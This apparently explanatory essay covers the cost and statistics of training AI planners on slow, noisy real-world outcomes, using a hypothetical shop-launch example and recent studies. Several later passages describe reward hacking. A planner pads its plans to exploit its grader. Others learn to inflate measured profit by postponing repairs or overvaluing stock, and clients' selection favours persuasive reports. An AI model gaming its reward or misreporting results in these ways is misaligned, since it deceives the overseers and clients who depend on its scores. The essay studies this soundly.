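Jiang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on search questions with the step scores alone, using outcomes only to monitor its progress. Its success rate rose steadily, and it ended up only slightly worse than a model trained on outcomes. They suggest using such scores where measuring outcomes is expensive, since the trainer can learn them from runs whose results are already known. This is close to training a planner on the scores of a predictor that has learned from past launches.

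However, these tasks take minutes and involve little outside noise, so success is good evidence about the steps that led to it. A complete training step on the search questions, including all the runs, took about four minutes. In the shop example, by contrast, a planner that learned to imitate the successful launches would be learning mostly from luck. Even after adjusting for differences between shops, the plans behind the more profitable half of launches are on average only $2,500 better than the average plan, compared with $8,000 if luck played no part.

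### When denser credit rewards lucky actions

Small samples of steps can mislead even in these quiet environments. GiGPO, an extension of GRPO, finds situations that several runs in a group reached and compares the results that followed each action. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes eight runs that reached the same situation. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. The other took action B and also succeeded. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, GiGPO's formula gives B a step credit of +0.38 and A an average of −0.05, even though only one run took B.

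The share of repeated situations with this kind of uneven evidence rose from 9 to 28 percent during training, as the agent settled on its preferred actions and the others appeared only once or twice in a group. The reward fluctuated widely late in training.

Their alternative, ECPO, first pulls each action's average result toward the average for the situation. An action that occurred $n$ times keeps $n/(n+2)$ of its difference from that average. This is the same shrinkage that corrects the scores of winning plans, with luck assumed to have twice the variance of the differences between actions. In the shop example, luck has nine times the variance. ECPO then reduces the step credit, and the reduction is larger when less of the variance in results lies between actions rather than within them. In the example with eight runs, only 2 percent lies between A and B, so almost none of B's credit remains.

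With a model of 1.5 billion weights, ECPO had a success rate of 92.7 percent on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, compared with 87.5 percent for GiGPO. On WebShop, a simulated online store, ECPO reached 71.9 percent and GiGPO 64.6 percent. Either correction alone gained only about 2 percentage points on ALFWorld. With a 7-billion-weight model, ECPO's gains over GiGPO shrank to 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop, and the WebShop difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

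Denser credit still improved results greatly overall. GRPO, which uses only the final result, reached 72.8 percent on ALFWorld with the smaller model, well below GiGPO. Increasing the runs per group from eight to ten also helped both GiGPO, which reached 90.6 percent, and ECPO, which reached 94.5 percent.

ECPO depends on actions being repeated in the same situation, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. When each action in a situation occurs only once, the measured variance within actions is zero, so ECPO's formula attributes all the variation to the actions and none to luck. This always happens with a planner that writes a different plan every time. The trainer would need to estimate σ another way, such as by executing a few plans repeatedly.

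### How the cost grows with the steps still to come

*The Variance of Thought* calculates how many runs it takes to evaluate one step when many uncertain steps follow. In its main example, a task is a chain of choices, one wrong choice ends the task with a reward of zero, and only a run without mistakes earns 1. Suppose the agent chooses correctly with probability $p$ at the step in question, and then completes the rest with probability $P$. For the estimated benefit of the correct choice to be as large as its standard error, the trainer needs about

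$$n=\frac{1-P}{(1-p)^2P}$$

runs that include the correct choice. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time at every step, this is 187 runs with ten steps remaining and about 19,300 with fifty. Nearly all of those runs fail later, whatever the agent did at this step. Restarting from the middle of the task doesn't avoid the cost, because the restarted runs fail just as often.

A predictor can avoid this problem by working backwards one step at a time. The chance of success from the current step is the chance of getting the next step right multiplied by the chance of success after that. The predictor's error must then be small relative to the chance it is estimating. With fifty steps remaining, the chance of success is about 0.005, so a predictor that is off by 0.01 is useless. The paper predicts that models which estimate the logarithm of the chance of success will do best on long tasks,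 but reports no experiments.

The number of executions needed to train a planner depends on how its executor's mistakes affect the outcome. If a launch succeeds only when the executor gets fifty steps right, the success rate is tiny even though the planner acted only once. Profit is usually less sensitive to a single mistake, because a late delivery reduces it without wiping it out, and the number of executions needed then doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps.

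When outside events affect the task, even a perfect predictor leaves some noise in the credit for each later step. *The Variance of Thought* concludes that separating these events from the agent's choices requires repeated runs of the same action from the same situation, but leaves open how many. A trainer can repeat runs this way in a simulator but not in a real shop.

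## Shortening the wait with early indicators, outcome predictors and simulators

A company that can't rerun six months in a real shop can instead reward the planner based on a substitute for the final profit, such as first-month sales, a model's forecast, a judge's opinion or the profit of a simulated shop. Most substitutes are available sooner than the real result and depend less on luck. But a substitute can be biased, giving high scores to plans that don't earn more.

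### How much bias is acceptable

Suppose a substitute misses a plan's true quality by a fixed amount $b$, and its score also varies randomly with variance $v$. Its average squared error is $b^2+v$. The average of $k$ real executions has no bias and a variance of $\sigma^2/k$, so the substitute is the better measure of that plan if

$$b^2+v<\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of executions of the plan that the company can afford. In the shop example, with an accurate forecast for the shop, one execution has an error variance of 900. A substitute that is off by 15 and has almost no random variation has a squared error of 225, which makes it as good as four executions.

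Only bias that differs between plans matters here, because the baseline removes any error that all plans share.

Averaging over many launches reduces the error from luck but not the bias of a predictor, so for training, the two should be compared on what the planner learns from all the launches together. In the example with 20 choices, the better option in each choice earns about 4.5 thousand dollars more. Estimating this difference from $N$ launches gives a variance of about 4,000/$N$. A predictor that overrates discounts by 8 thousand dollars has a squared error of 64 in the same units, so real launches measure the effect of discounts better once there are more than about 62 of them. For this choice, the predictor is more accurate if a company can afford only 30 launches, and the launches are more accurate if it can afford 200.

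### Early indicators

Doctors often judge a heart drug by its effect on blood pressure, long before they can count heart attacks. A shop's early indicators might be its first-month sales, its number of returning customers and its reviews. Economists call such measurements *surrogates*. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang combine several of them into one number, the result one would expect given the indicators. If $s$ stands for the indicators, the index is

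$$h(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,x]$$

which the company can estimate from old launches that have already reached month six. It then rewards new plans with the index as soon as the indicators are in.

This gives the right answer on average if the plan affects the final result only through the indicators. In that case, knowing the plan adds nothing once one knows $s$ and the brief, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,y]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,x,y]\mid x,y\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[h(s,x)\mid x,y\big]$$

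Only the second step needs the condition. The relationship between indicators and profit must also be the same now as in the old launches.

When both conditions hold, an index is better than the profit it predicts, because it leaves out all the luck that comes later. In the milestone example, 200 of the 900 units of variance from luck arose before the opening, 300 between the opening and the month-three review, and 400 after it. With an accurate index, the numbers would be:

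| Reward | Wait | Variance from luck | Executions per plan to detect a gap of 10 | Executions to learn the 20 choices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual profit | 6 months | 900 | 142 | 200 |
| Index at the review | 3 months | 500 | 79 | 120 |
| Index at the opening | 1 month | 200 | 32 | 60 |

The earliest index is the most likely to violate the condition, even though it looks best in every column. Suppose that in past launches every extra $1,000 of first-month sales went with $3,000 more profit by month six, because popular shops sell more throughout. An opening discount then persuades customers to buy in month one what they would have bought in month two. First-month sales rise by $4,000 and the index by $12,000, but profit doesn't rise. The planner learns to offer discounts, and more launches only make it learn this faster.

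Adding an indicator for second-month sales would fix this error. To look for others, the company can wait for a set of launches to finish and check whether some kinds of plan regularly end below their index. Detecting an error of 12 in the effect of discounts would take about 150 completed launches, half of them with discounts, because luck after month one adds noise to the final results.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a randomized job-training programme in California with nine years of employment records. The first year and a half of data was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard error was 35 percent smaller than that of the direct estimate, an improvement that would otherwise take about 2.4 times as many participants. This is encouraging, but early employment is unusually closely related to later employment. Also, nobody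 had designed the programme to raise the early figures, whereas a planner that receives the index as its reward would be trained to raise them.

An index can also help when the market changes faster than results arrive. Vernade and colleagues showed that learning is impossible when every result is obsolete on arrival. They also prove that it becomes possible if early signals are available and their relationship to the final result stays fixed. The company can then see that a discount has stopped attracting customers without waiting to measure the effect on profit.

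### Choosing too early in a simulator

Researchers can use a simulator to measure how much is lost by judging too soon. Business Arena, built by Pan and colleagues, can save the complete state of a simulated shop, including the agent's files and context, and start several continuations from the same point. An evaluator can keep the most promising continuation, discard the rest and branch again later.

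Selecting too often could do harm if the evaluator judges agents by their current net worth. The simulator values unsold stock at 85 percent of what it cost, so an agent's net worth falls by $6,000 as soon as it spends $40,000 on stock. An agent that buys nothing loses only the day's fixed cost of $200. Daily selection would favour the second agent, although it has nothing to sell. Waiting longer between selections would give the first agent time to sell some of its stock.

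Using simulated profit as the reward avoids the delay, and repeated runs can average out the luck. The remaining problem is that the simulated market differs from the real one. Pan and colleagues checked that clearly bad behaviour leads to worse results in their market. For example, a shop that covered its full costs when setting prices reached $144,069 on average, while one that priced close to the purchase cost ended with $35,697. Such tests show that the simulator scores sensible plans above foolish ones. To train a planner that already writes sensible plans, the simulator must also rank those plans correctly against each other, and only real executions can test that.

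### Pooling launches that nobody repeated

An outcome predictor forecasts the result from the brief and the plan, so it needs no indicators from the new launch. Reward redistribution becomes this kind of predictor when the planner acts only once, so the predictor's accuracy matters for both methods.

Suppose the company has executed 1,000 different plans once each, and 20 features of a plan, such as its discount and its opening stock, fully capture its quality. A linear regression on $p$ features and $N$ results predicts the quality of similar plans with an error variance of about

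$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{N}=900\times\frac{20}{1{,}000}=18$$

The signal has a variance of 100, so the predictions have a correlation of about 0.92 with true quality. They are as accurate as the average of 50 executions of the same plan, even though nobody executed any plan twice. As with the 20 choices, each launch provides information about every feature. But the 1,000 launches cost $50 million, unless most are old launches that the company paid for anyway.

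Missing features limit the accuracy. If the 20 features capture only 70 of the 100 units of variance in quality, the error variance rises to about 49. More launches can reduce it to no lower than 30. That remaining 30 might come from how well the parts of the plan fit together, which is easily left out of a list of features.

Training the planner on the predictions creates another problem, because the error variance of 18 applies only to plans like those in the records. In a linear model, the error variance grows with the square of a plan's distance from the average plan. For a plan three times as far from the average as a typical one, it is 162, which is more than the signal, and that assumes the relationship is still linear that far out. Training also moves the planner toward plans with high predicted scores, some of which are good and some of which the model overrates.

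### Language models as predictors

A language model can take a whole plan as input, instead of a list of features, and may already have learned something about the subject. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict how much a change to an AI system, such as a different learning-rate schedule, will improve it. They collected 2,653 records of real experiments, which had taken 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors. The model, Claude Opus 5 in most tests, received a description of the system and the proposed change. In some tests it could also read records of earlier experiments on the same system.

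They measured the rank correlation between predicted and real improvements, for changes that were not in the records. For comparison, they gave the same records to two simple statistical methods. One averages the results of the most similar past experiments, and the other is ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients toward zero:

| Experiments on | Records | Language model without records | Similar experiments | Ridge regression | Language model with records |
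|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Teaching mathematics from a stronger model | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The records raised the language model's average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. In the small-model experiments, they helped more than extra reasoning did. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

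A company would care most about the best candidates. When the predictor chose three of 16 proposed changes to execute, the records reduced the average shortfall from the best available change by 58 percent. Averaging similar experiments was better than the language model at choosing changes that make a model run faster, even though it ranked the changes much worse overall. So a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that a predictor will pick the best candidates.

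Records from other systems helped too, though less. With 244 records from four other systems and none from the target, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The simple methods did worse than the language model did without any records, and one failure shows why. Most of the systems improved when they switched to a variant of the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's weights, so the averaging method predicted that Nanochat would improve by 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude, without any records, had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035. A retailer that pools launches from different towns could make the same mistake by expecting a discount to work in a town where competitors already offer it.

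These tests are favourable to the predictor in one important way. Nobody had trained a planner to write changes that the predictor would like.

### Using the predictions as rewards

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a planner this way to propose changes to the training of small language models, a task much like the one on which Si and colleagues executed about 19,000 ideas. Lin and colleagues estimate that executing 25,600 proposals, each with a training run of 45 processor-hours, would cost over $16 million. Their own runs cost about $200 each, and 25,600 of those would still cost about $5 million.

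Instead, an unmodified language model, GPT-6 Sol, used 100 records of real experiments to predict the gain from each proposal. The planner, Qwen3.8-27B, received the predicted gain as its reward, with adjustments that favoured variety and penalized repeats. Three times during training, the researchers executed some of the current planner's proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the real results to the predictor's records. In total, they used 200 real executions, and the predictor scored about 24,600 proposals.

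They then tested the planner with real executions on tasks it hadn't trained on. Before the planner was trained, its average proposal for ordinary language models, which write text from left to right, made the model worse by 7.9 thousandths of a bit per byte. After training, its average proposal improved the model by 17.1 thousandths. GPT-6 Sol's proposals gave an average improvement of 6.5 thousandths, so the planner had become better than the model that scored it. The share of the planner's proposals that were harmful fell from 70 to 39 percent.

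The real executions during training were essential. Lin and colleagues also trained a planner on a predictor that kept its original 100 records. After 16 training steps, this predictor correctly ranked 72 percent of pairs of proposals for the same task. After 128 steps, it ranked 37 percent correctly, which is worse than chance. The predictor that received new results still ranked 61 percent correctly at 128 steps, after a fourth update had brought its total to 236 executions.

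The fixed predictor failed, for example, on one change to Nanochat's optimizer. It predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on the reward scale, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. The share of Nanochat proposals that included the change grew from 30 to 79 percent within 64 steps. In the other training run, the first set of real executions showed the error, and the share dropped to 8 percent.

This is the best evidence so far that a planner can learn from predicted outcomes with few executions. It comes from a field where results arrive within hours or days and a repeated run usually gives nearly the same result. A shop that launched an overrated discount would learn much less from the first disappointing result, because luck alone gives its results a standard deviation of 30.

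### Judging plans before anyone carries them out

One can check human experts' predictions of outcomes in the same way. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out one research idea about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a language model the other 24. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers who scored the finished projects knew whether an idea came from an expert or the model. Other reviewers had scored the same ideas before they were carried out.

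Before execution, the AI ideas scored 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After execution, the AI ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas stayed at 4.8. With so few ideas, the gap between the two groups after execution could be chance, but the difference in how far their scores fell is statistically significant on all four criteria. Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed that the method would work. They also gave credit for ambitious studies that nobody could carry out as described. They were impressed, for example, that one AI idea planned to have native speakers of several languages rate the results, but the researcher used an AI judge instead to save time and money. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a human evaluation this way, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

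An error that inflates the scores of all AI plans equally wouldn't harm a trainer who compares those plans only with each other, but the scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Part of this mismatch must be noise, since each project had only four or five reviewers and one executor. The final scores were also opinions, though better informed ones. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that expert scores given before execution would rank an AI planner's proposals well.

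Goel and colleagues trained a research planner on rubric rewards, which rest on the same kind of judgment. Experts who compared the plans expected the trained model's plan to lead to better results 73 percent of the time, but preferred it for feasibility only 36 percent of the time and for clarity of execution 44 percent. By these ratings, training improved the plans in the ways that are easiest to see on paper but made them harder to carry out.

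The planner also learned to exploit its grader. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger AI model stopped keeping up. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the grader's scores. The grader rated these plans as increasingly economical, while the stronger model rated them as less so. Goel and colleagues used the planner from step 100 to avoid the worst of this. Researchers can use a stronger judge to find a weaker one's errors, but they have to execute the plans to find errors that both judges miss.

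### Correcting a cheap score with a few expensive ones

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how few expert judgments are enough to keep a weaker judge useful. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write experiment plans for AI safety research. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert, and Haiku itself was the weaker judge. Training on the weaker judge's scores achieved 39 percent of the improvement that training on the expert's scores did, before the expert's scores for the plans began to fall. When the researchers regularly retrained the weaker judge on the expert's written assessments of new plans, they achieved all of the improvement with a tenth as many expert judgments.

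In a similar experiment with short stories, a judge that learned only from the expert's numbers stopped being useful within 200 steps of each update, while one that also learned from the expert's written explanations lasted much longer. This suggests that a company should record why each launch succeeded or failed, as well as its profit. But even the versions of the method that used fewer expert judgments needed thousands of them, and 3,000 launches would cost $150 million.

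Ye and Benton also derive a simple condition for when training on a cheap score $\hat r$ raises the true reward $r$. To a first approximation, a small update changes the average true reward by an amount proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r,\hat r\mid x)\big]$$

so the two scores must be positively correlated among plans for the same brief. In their experiments this was a useful guide but no guarantee, since the true reward sometimes fell despite a positive correlation. Checking it against real launches is also expensive. Even the pooled predictor with a correlation of 0.92 with true quality has a correlation of only 0.29 with single results, and the company would need about 90 launches to be reasonably sure of detecting that.

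Statisticians have a more direct way to remove bias. Suppose the company wants to know the average quality of the plans its planner now writes. It has the predictor score $M$ plans, executes a random sample of $n$ of them, and adds the average error in the sample to the average prediction:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat q_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\hat q_i)$$

Here $\hat q$ is the predicted result of a plan and $r$ its measured result. If the predictor overrates all plans by 20, the second term is about −20 and cancels the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) how to calculate valid confidence intervals for estimates of this kind, however bad the predictor is. The prediction acts as a *control variate*, a quantity with a known average that one subtracts to reduce noise. Multiplying both $\hat q$ terms by a well-chosen factor keeps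 a useless predictor from adding noise.

With many predictions, the variance of the estimate is about $\operatorname{Var}(r-\hat q)/n$, compared with $\operatorname{Var}(r)/n$ for executions alone. Even a perfect predictor of plan quality can't predict luck, so the largest possible fraction of executions saved equals the single-run reliability. In the shop example this is 10 percent, so a shop using an exact correction needs nearly as many launches as it would without the predictor. For the AI models in Business Arena, whose single-run reliability is 0.626, the largest saving would be 63 percent.

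A few launches can still show whether the predictor is badly wrong. Suppose it rates the current planner's plans 30 above those of the untrained planner, when they are only 12 better. Launching 49 plans from each planner at the same time would have about an 80 percent chance of revealing this error of 18. The company would then know to stop training on this predictor, but not which features of the plans the predictor overrates.

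Finding those features requires choosing launches differently. With the same total of 200 executions, Lin and colleagues got an average gain of 17.1 when they executed the proposals with the highest predictions, and only 10.8 when they chose at random among the current planner's proposals. Training is about to push the planner toward plans with the highest predictions, so errors in those predictions do the most damage. But these proposals are also more overrated than most, so subtracting their average error from every prediction would overcorrect. A company that wants to improve the predictor and also measure its remaining error needs to execute some of the top-rated plans for the first purpose and a separate random sample for the second.

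## Setting a budget and deciding whether to train on outcomes

Even a planner that learns from a predictor's scores needs some real executions to correct the predictor. Any programme that uses outcomes therefore needs a budget for executions, and a company can work out most of it before the first launch.

### From pilot to stopping rule

The calculation starts with σ, which the company can estimate by launching each of 20 plans twice, for $2 million. The differences within the pairs give σ to within about 16 percent. The same 40 launches are nearly useless for measuring τ. If the true single-run reliability is 0.10, its estimate from the 20 pairs has a standard error of 0.23. Launching each plan ten times would reduce the standard error to 0.06, but those 200 launches would cost $10 million, as much as a round of training.

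It is cheaper to measure σ and then calculate how large τ must be for training to pay off. In the example with 20 choices, after a training round of 200 launches the planner earns about $31,000 more per launch if τ is 10, but only about $8,900 more if τ is 5, because the choices matter less and the planner gets fewer of them right. The round recovers its cost after about 325 later launches if τ is 10 and about 1,100 if τ is 5. A company that expects to open 500 more shops breaks even if τ is about 8, so it should go ahead only if it has reason to think its planner's plans differ that much.

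The delay runs from writing the plan to getting a result the trainer can use. If a launch takes six months and the accounts close two months later, the company completes three rounds in two years, not four.

The company can then reduce the noise, using only variables that the plan couldn't have affected, but it should count only the reductions it has tested on old launches. Suppose it budgets for 92 launches because it expects records of outside shocks to explain 60 percent of the luck. If they explain nothing, it will get about 15 of the round's 20 choices right instead of 17.

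Money and time follow from the schedule:

$$\text{cost}=T\,B\,c,\qquad \text{time}=T\,L\,\lceil B/P\rceil$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $B$ is the number of executions in each round, $c$ is the price of one execution, and $L$ is the delay. $P$ is the number of executions that can run at once, and the brackets mean rounding up. Increasing $P$ shortens a round only until $P$ reaches $B$.

Before committing this budget, the company should compare training on outcomes with training on a substitute reward. If it can afford only about 30 launches, it may do better to train on a predictor of outcomes and use the launches to correct that predictor.

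The company also has to decide in advance which result would end the programme, because after spending six months and $10 million it will be tempted to blame a disappointing result on bad luck. For example, it could launch 50 plans from the trained planner and 50 from the untrained one at the same time, in randomly assigned shops, and stop if the trained planner's lead is below $15,000. If the trained planner's true gain were $31,000, it would pass this test more than 99 percent of the time. It would pass 17 percent of the time if the gain were $8,900, and about 1 percent of the time if there were no gain. The company should look at the results only once.

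### Experiments that finish within hours

Si and colleagues' two training runs used 10,240 and 8,704 executions. At 25 minutes on eight graphics processors per execution, the 8,704 executions use about 29,000 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, that is $87,000, or $10 per execution. These executions alone take 28 hours on 1,024 processors, or 19 days on 64.

At these prices even τ is cheap to measure, since running 20 ideas ten times each would cost $2,000. Money and delay therefore don't prevent training on outcomes here. It is still unclear whether the planner learns anything more useful than how to avoid failed executions.

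### Changes to thousands of online shops

In this invented example, a platform hosts 5,000 online shops, and its planner writes a set of changes for each, such as new delivery terms and a new page layout. Results take three weeks. The standard deviation of the plans' true effects, τ, is $20 per shop, and that of the noise, σ, is $200 after adjusting for each shop's earlier profit. The single-run reliability is therefore 0.01, a tenth of the figure for shop launches.

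Cheap parallel executions make up for a very weak signal here. If a set of changes consists of 50 additive choices, one round of 5,000 shops is still enough to get 84 percent of them right. At $40 per execution, the round costs $200,000. The improved planner would earn about $97 more per shop every three weeks, or roughly $480,000 across the platform, and the company could run 17 rounds a year.

The weakness of this budget is that it relies on profit measured over only three weeks. A change that persuades customers to buy early looks profitable over that period, so three-week profit is an early indicator of what the platform wants. Shops on one platform may also take customers from each other, which would make the measured gains too large.

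### Launches that take six months

Copying Si and colleagues' schedule of 40 rounds of 256 executions each would take 20 years and cost $512 million at $50,000 per launch. A schedule designed for fast experiments suits slow ones badly. These figures aren't a minimum, though, because Si and colleagues didn't test how few rounds would be enough. Their separate search, which left the model's weights unchanged, lasted only ten rounds. On the first task, it found its best idea within the first 150 executions. On the second, a search with GPT-5 clearly beat the best of an equal number of ideas that the model proposed without seeing results, so even one or two rounds of feedback helped.

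The cost could also be higher than $512 million. If luck hardly affected the experiments on AI training, then getting equally precise updates at a reliability of 0.10 would take about ten times as many launches and cost $5 billion.

A more sensible programme for the shop example has a pilot of 40 launches, one training round of 200 and a final test of 100. It costs $17 million, takes a year and a half, and pays for itself after about 550 later launches:

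| | AI training experiments | Online-shop changes | Shop launches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait for a result | 25 minutes | 3 weeks | 6 months |
| Price of one execution | about $10 | $40 | $50,000 |
| Executions in the programme | 8,704 | 5,000 | 340 |
| Total price | about $87,000 | $200,000 | $17 million |
| Shortest possible duration | 28 hours | 3 weeks | 18 months |

A company that opens 20 shops a year would take 27 years to recover the $17 million, so it shouldn't train its own planner on outcomes. But if the company would have opened the 340 shops anyway, the programme costs only the measurement, the random assignment and whatever profit the company loses by trying plans it wouldn't have chosen.

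### Pooling results across clients

A firm that sells its planner to many clients is in this favourable position because the clients pay for the launches. If they make 2,000 launches a year, the firm gets 1,000 results every six months. With a reliability of 0.10, that is enough to get 84 percent of 100 additive choices right. Even without adjusting for differences between shops, it is enough to reach the same accuracy on about 38 choices.

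This is the strongest practical argument that outcome training can work for slow plans, but it requires clients to measure profit in the same way, report their failures as well as their successes, and follow plans they wouldn't have picked themselves. The best choice may also differ between clients, in which case the planner learns from the pooled average what suits a typical client. Even 1,000 results from the same half-year still come from a single state of the economy.

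### Skill from shorter tasks

A planner might also learn on short projects, where results are cheap, and carry the skill over to long ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested a version of this with school mathematics. They joined word problems into chains in which each answer supplied a number for the next problem, and rewarded a model of 3 billion weights only for the final answer. Training began with single problems and moved on in stages to chains of five. The other columns show models that had the same amount of computing but trained on only one length:

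| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained only on single problems | Trained only on chains of five | Trained in stages |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 20.4% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Before training, the model solved 83 percent of single problems but only 35 percent of pairs. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 69 percent of pairs. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require a separate skill, such as keeping track of intermediate answers, which the model can learn only from chains. Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. Accuracy rose from 22.9 to 47.1 percent on a set of logic puzzles but fell slightly on geometry.

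They also prove, for a simplified model, that the batch size needed to train directly on long chains grows exponentially with chain length, because almost every attempt fails. Training in stages reduces this growth to linear.

The experiment used small models, and even the best one failed on more than 90 percent of chains of five. More importantly for planning, a correct answer always earned its reward, so the only obstacle was the model's own mistakes. In the shop example, suppose that short, cheap promotions have already taught the planner 12 of the 20 choices. Learning the other eight still takes about 188 launches instead of 200, because each launch was already testing all 20 choices at once and the results still vary just as much by chance. But if a plan made money only when all 20 choices were right, the same head start would raise the success rate of a random plan from one in a million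 to one in 256.

### Silver and Sutton's case for real consequences

According to *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue more generally in their essay that rewards should come from an agent's experience of its environment instead of from "human prejudgement". They also object that language models have mostly aimed at results within one short exchange, while people pursue long-term goals for which a single step may bring no immediate benefit or even do harm. For example, a launch plan might lose money for three months to build a customer base. Judges who don't see the point of this will score the plan badly, and a planner that learns only from them will stop proposing it.

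*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, supports this direction because static datasets describe the past. But the argument establishes only that outcomes contain information that judges lack, not that a company can afford enough of them. According to The Decoder, Silver and Sutton expect constraints such as medical studies to slow reckless progress and regard this as good for safety, but the same delay is a disadvantage for a company that pays for the executions.

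Better algorithms might need fewer results, but in the example with 20 choices, even the best one would save at most about half of the launches, because a plain policy gradient already uses about half of the information in the profit figures. A comment on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a critical reply to the essay, argues that a good enough algorithm could learn long-term planning from sparse rewards and relatively little data. It cites human learning within one lifetime as proof that reinforcement learning in the real world can work with modest computing. That may be right, but to save more than half of the launches in the example, an algorithm would have to learn from something besides profit, as a human manager does when a customer explains why she left.

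### Barak and Edelman's case against long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that skill improves long-term plans enough for training on outcomes to matter much. They argue mainly that the world becomes harder to predict further into the future. Sophisticated weather models are much better than simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks with time until neither does better than a rule of thumb. They expect the same of business strategy, and therefore think an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive. In the terms of the shop example, they predict that τ is small compared with σ for long plans, however capable the planner.

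They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had an average cognitive score of 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence, because it shows who gets the job, not how much a more capable person would achieve in it. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.7 in the largest.

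Barak and Edelman expect useful training rewards to become exponentially rarer as an agent takes more actions that could each lead to a dead end. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can do that with a real company. The scarcity of rewards matters much less for a planner that acts only once.

In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that an AI system needs only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, so showing that most such strategies offer little isn't enough. Another argued that scientists and engineers, whom Barak and Edelman class as short-term workers, also depend on long-term plans. The proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, completed a programme that someone else had outlined without knowing whether it would succeed.

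The essay is also out of date in saying that reinforcement learning has had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings. But the later successes came mostly on tasks where results can be checked quickly, which is where Barak and Edelman expected AI to be strongest. They ask for research on how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning.

Their main argument is a claim about the size of τ, so a company can test it on its own plans. It probably holds for a ten-year strategy with many competitors, but it is less convincing for opening shops, where thousands of similar launches involve the same few decisions.

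### Planners that advise

Barak and Edelman contrast an AI chief executive, whose strategy people would have to follow blindly, with an AI adviser that explains how each decision would improve something measurable, such as market share. Such an adviser is easy to judge in advance, and when the outcome signal is weak, those judgments will shape the adviser more than results do. Suppose a trainer adds together two rewards with the same overall spread, a judge's score with a reliability of 0.8 and a launch result with a reliability of 0.10. The lasting differences between plans are then 2.8 times as large in the judge's score as in the launch result. The judge can also score thousands of plans for every one the company launches.

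The planner can still learn a habit that raises measured profit only slightly if it trains on enough launches. Suppose half of its plans postpone repairs until after month six, which raises measured profit by only $1,000. After 200 launches, the probability that the average update favours this habit is 59 percent, little better than chance. It rises to 84 percent after 4,000 launches and 95 percent after 10,800. One retailer will never make that many launches, but a vendor with many clients could.

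Noise gives little protection against the most effective ways to cheat, because the planner can learn a larger distortion from far fewer results. If half of the plans overvalue unsold stock, adding $30,000 to measured profit, about 15 launches give the update a 95 percent chance of favouring this trick. Reaching the same chance for one of the 20 honest choices takes about 540 launches.

Outcomes also affect planners when nobody trains on them, because clients keep the planners whose plans seem to work. Suppose two planners each start with half of the market, and one's plans earn $10,000 more per launch. Every client makes five launches and reconsiders its planner if its average result is below the market's. Even with accurate shop forecasts, a client of the better planner stays only 64 percent of the time. If the clients who reconsider choose in proportion to each planner's popularity, the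 better planner has 81 percent of the market after five such rounds.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that AI systems face different selection pressures from living things, because developers optimize them for tasks, not survival. Selection by clients weakens this contrast somewhat, because it favours any habit that keeps a planner in use, whether that is planning well, writing persuasive reports or producing profits that look high at renewal time.

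### A safety reason to keep outcomes out

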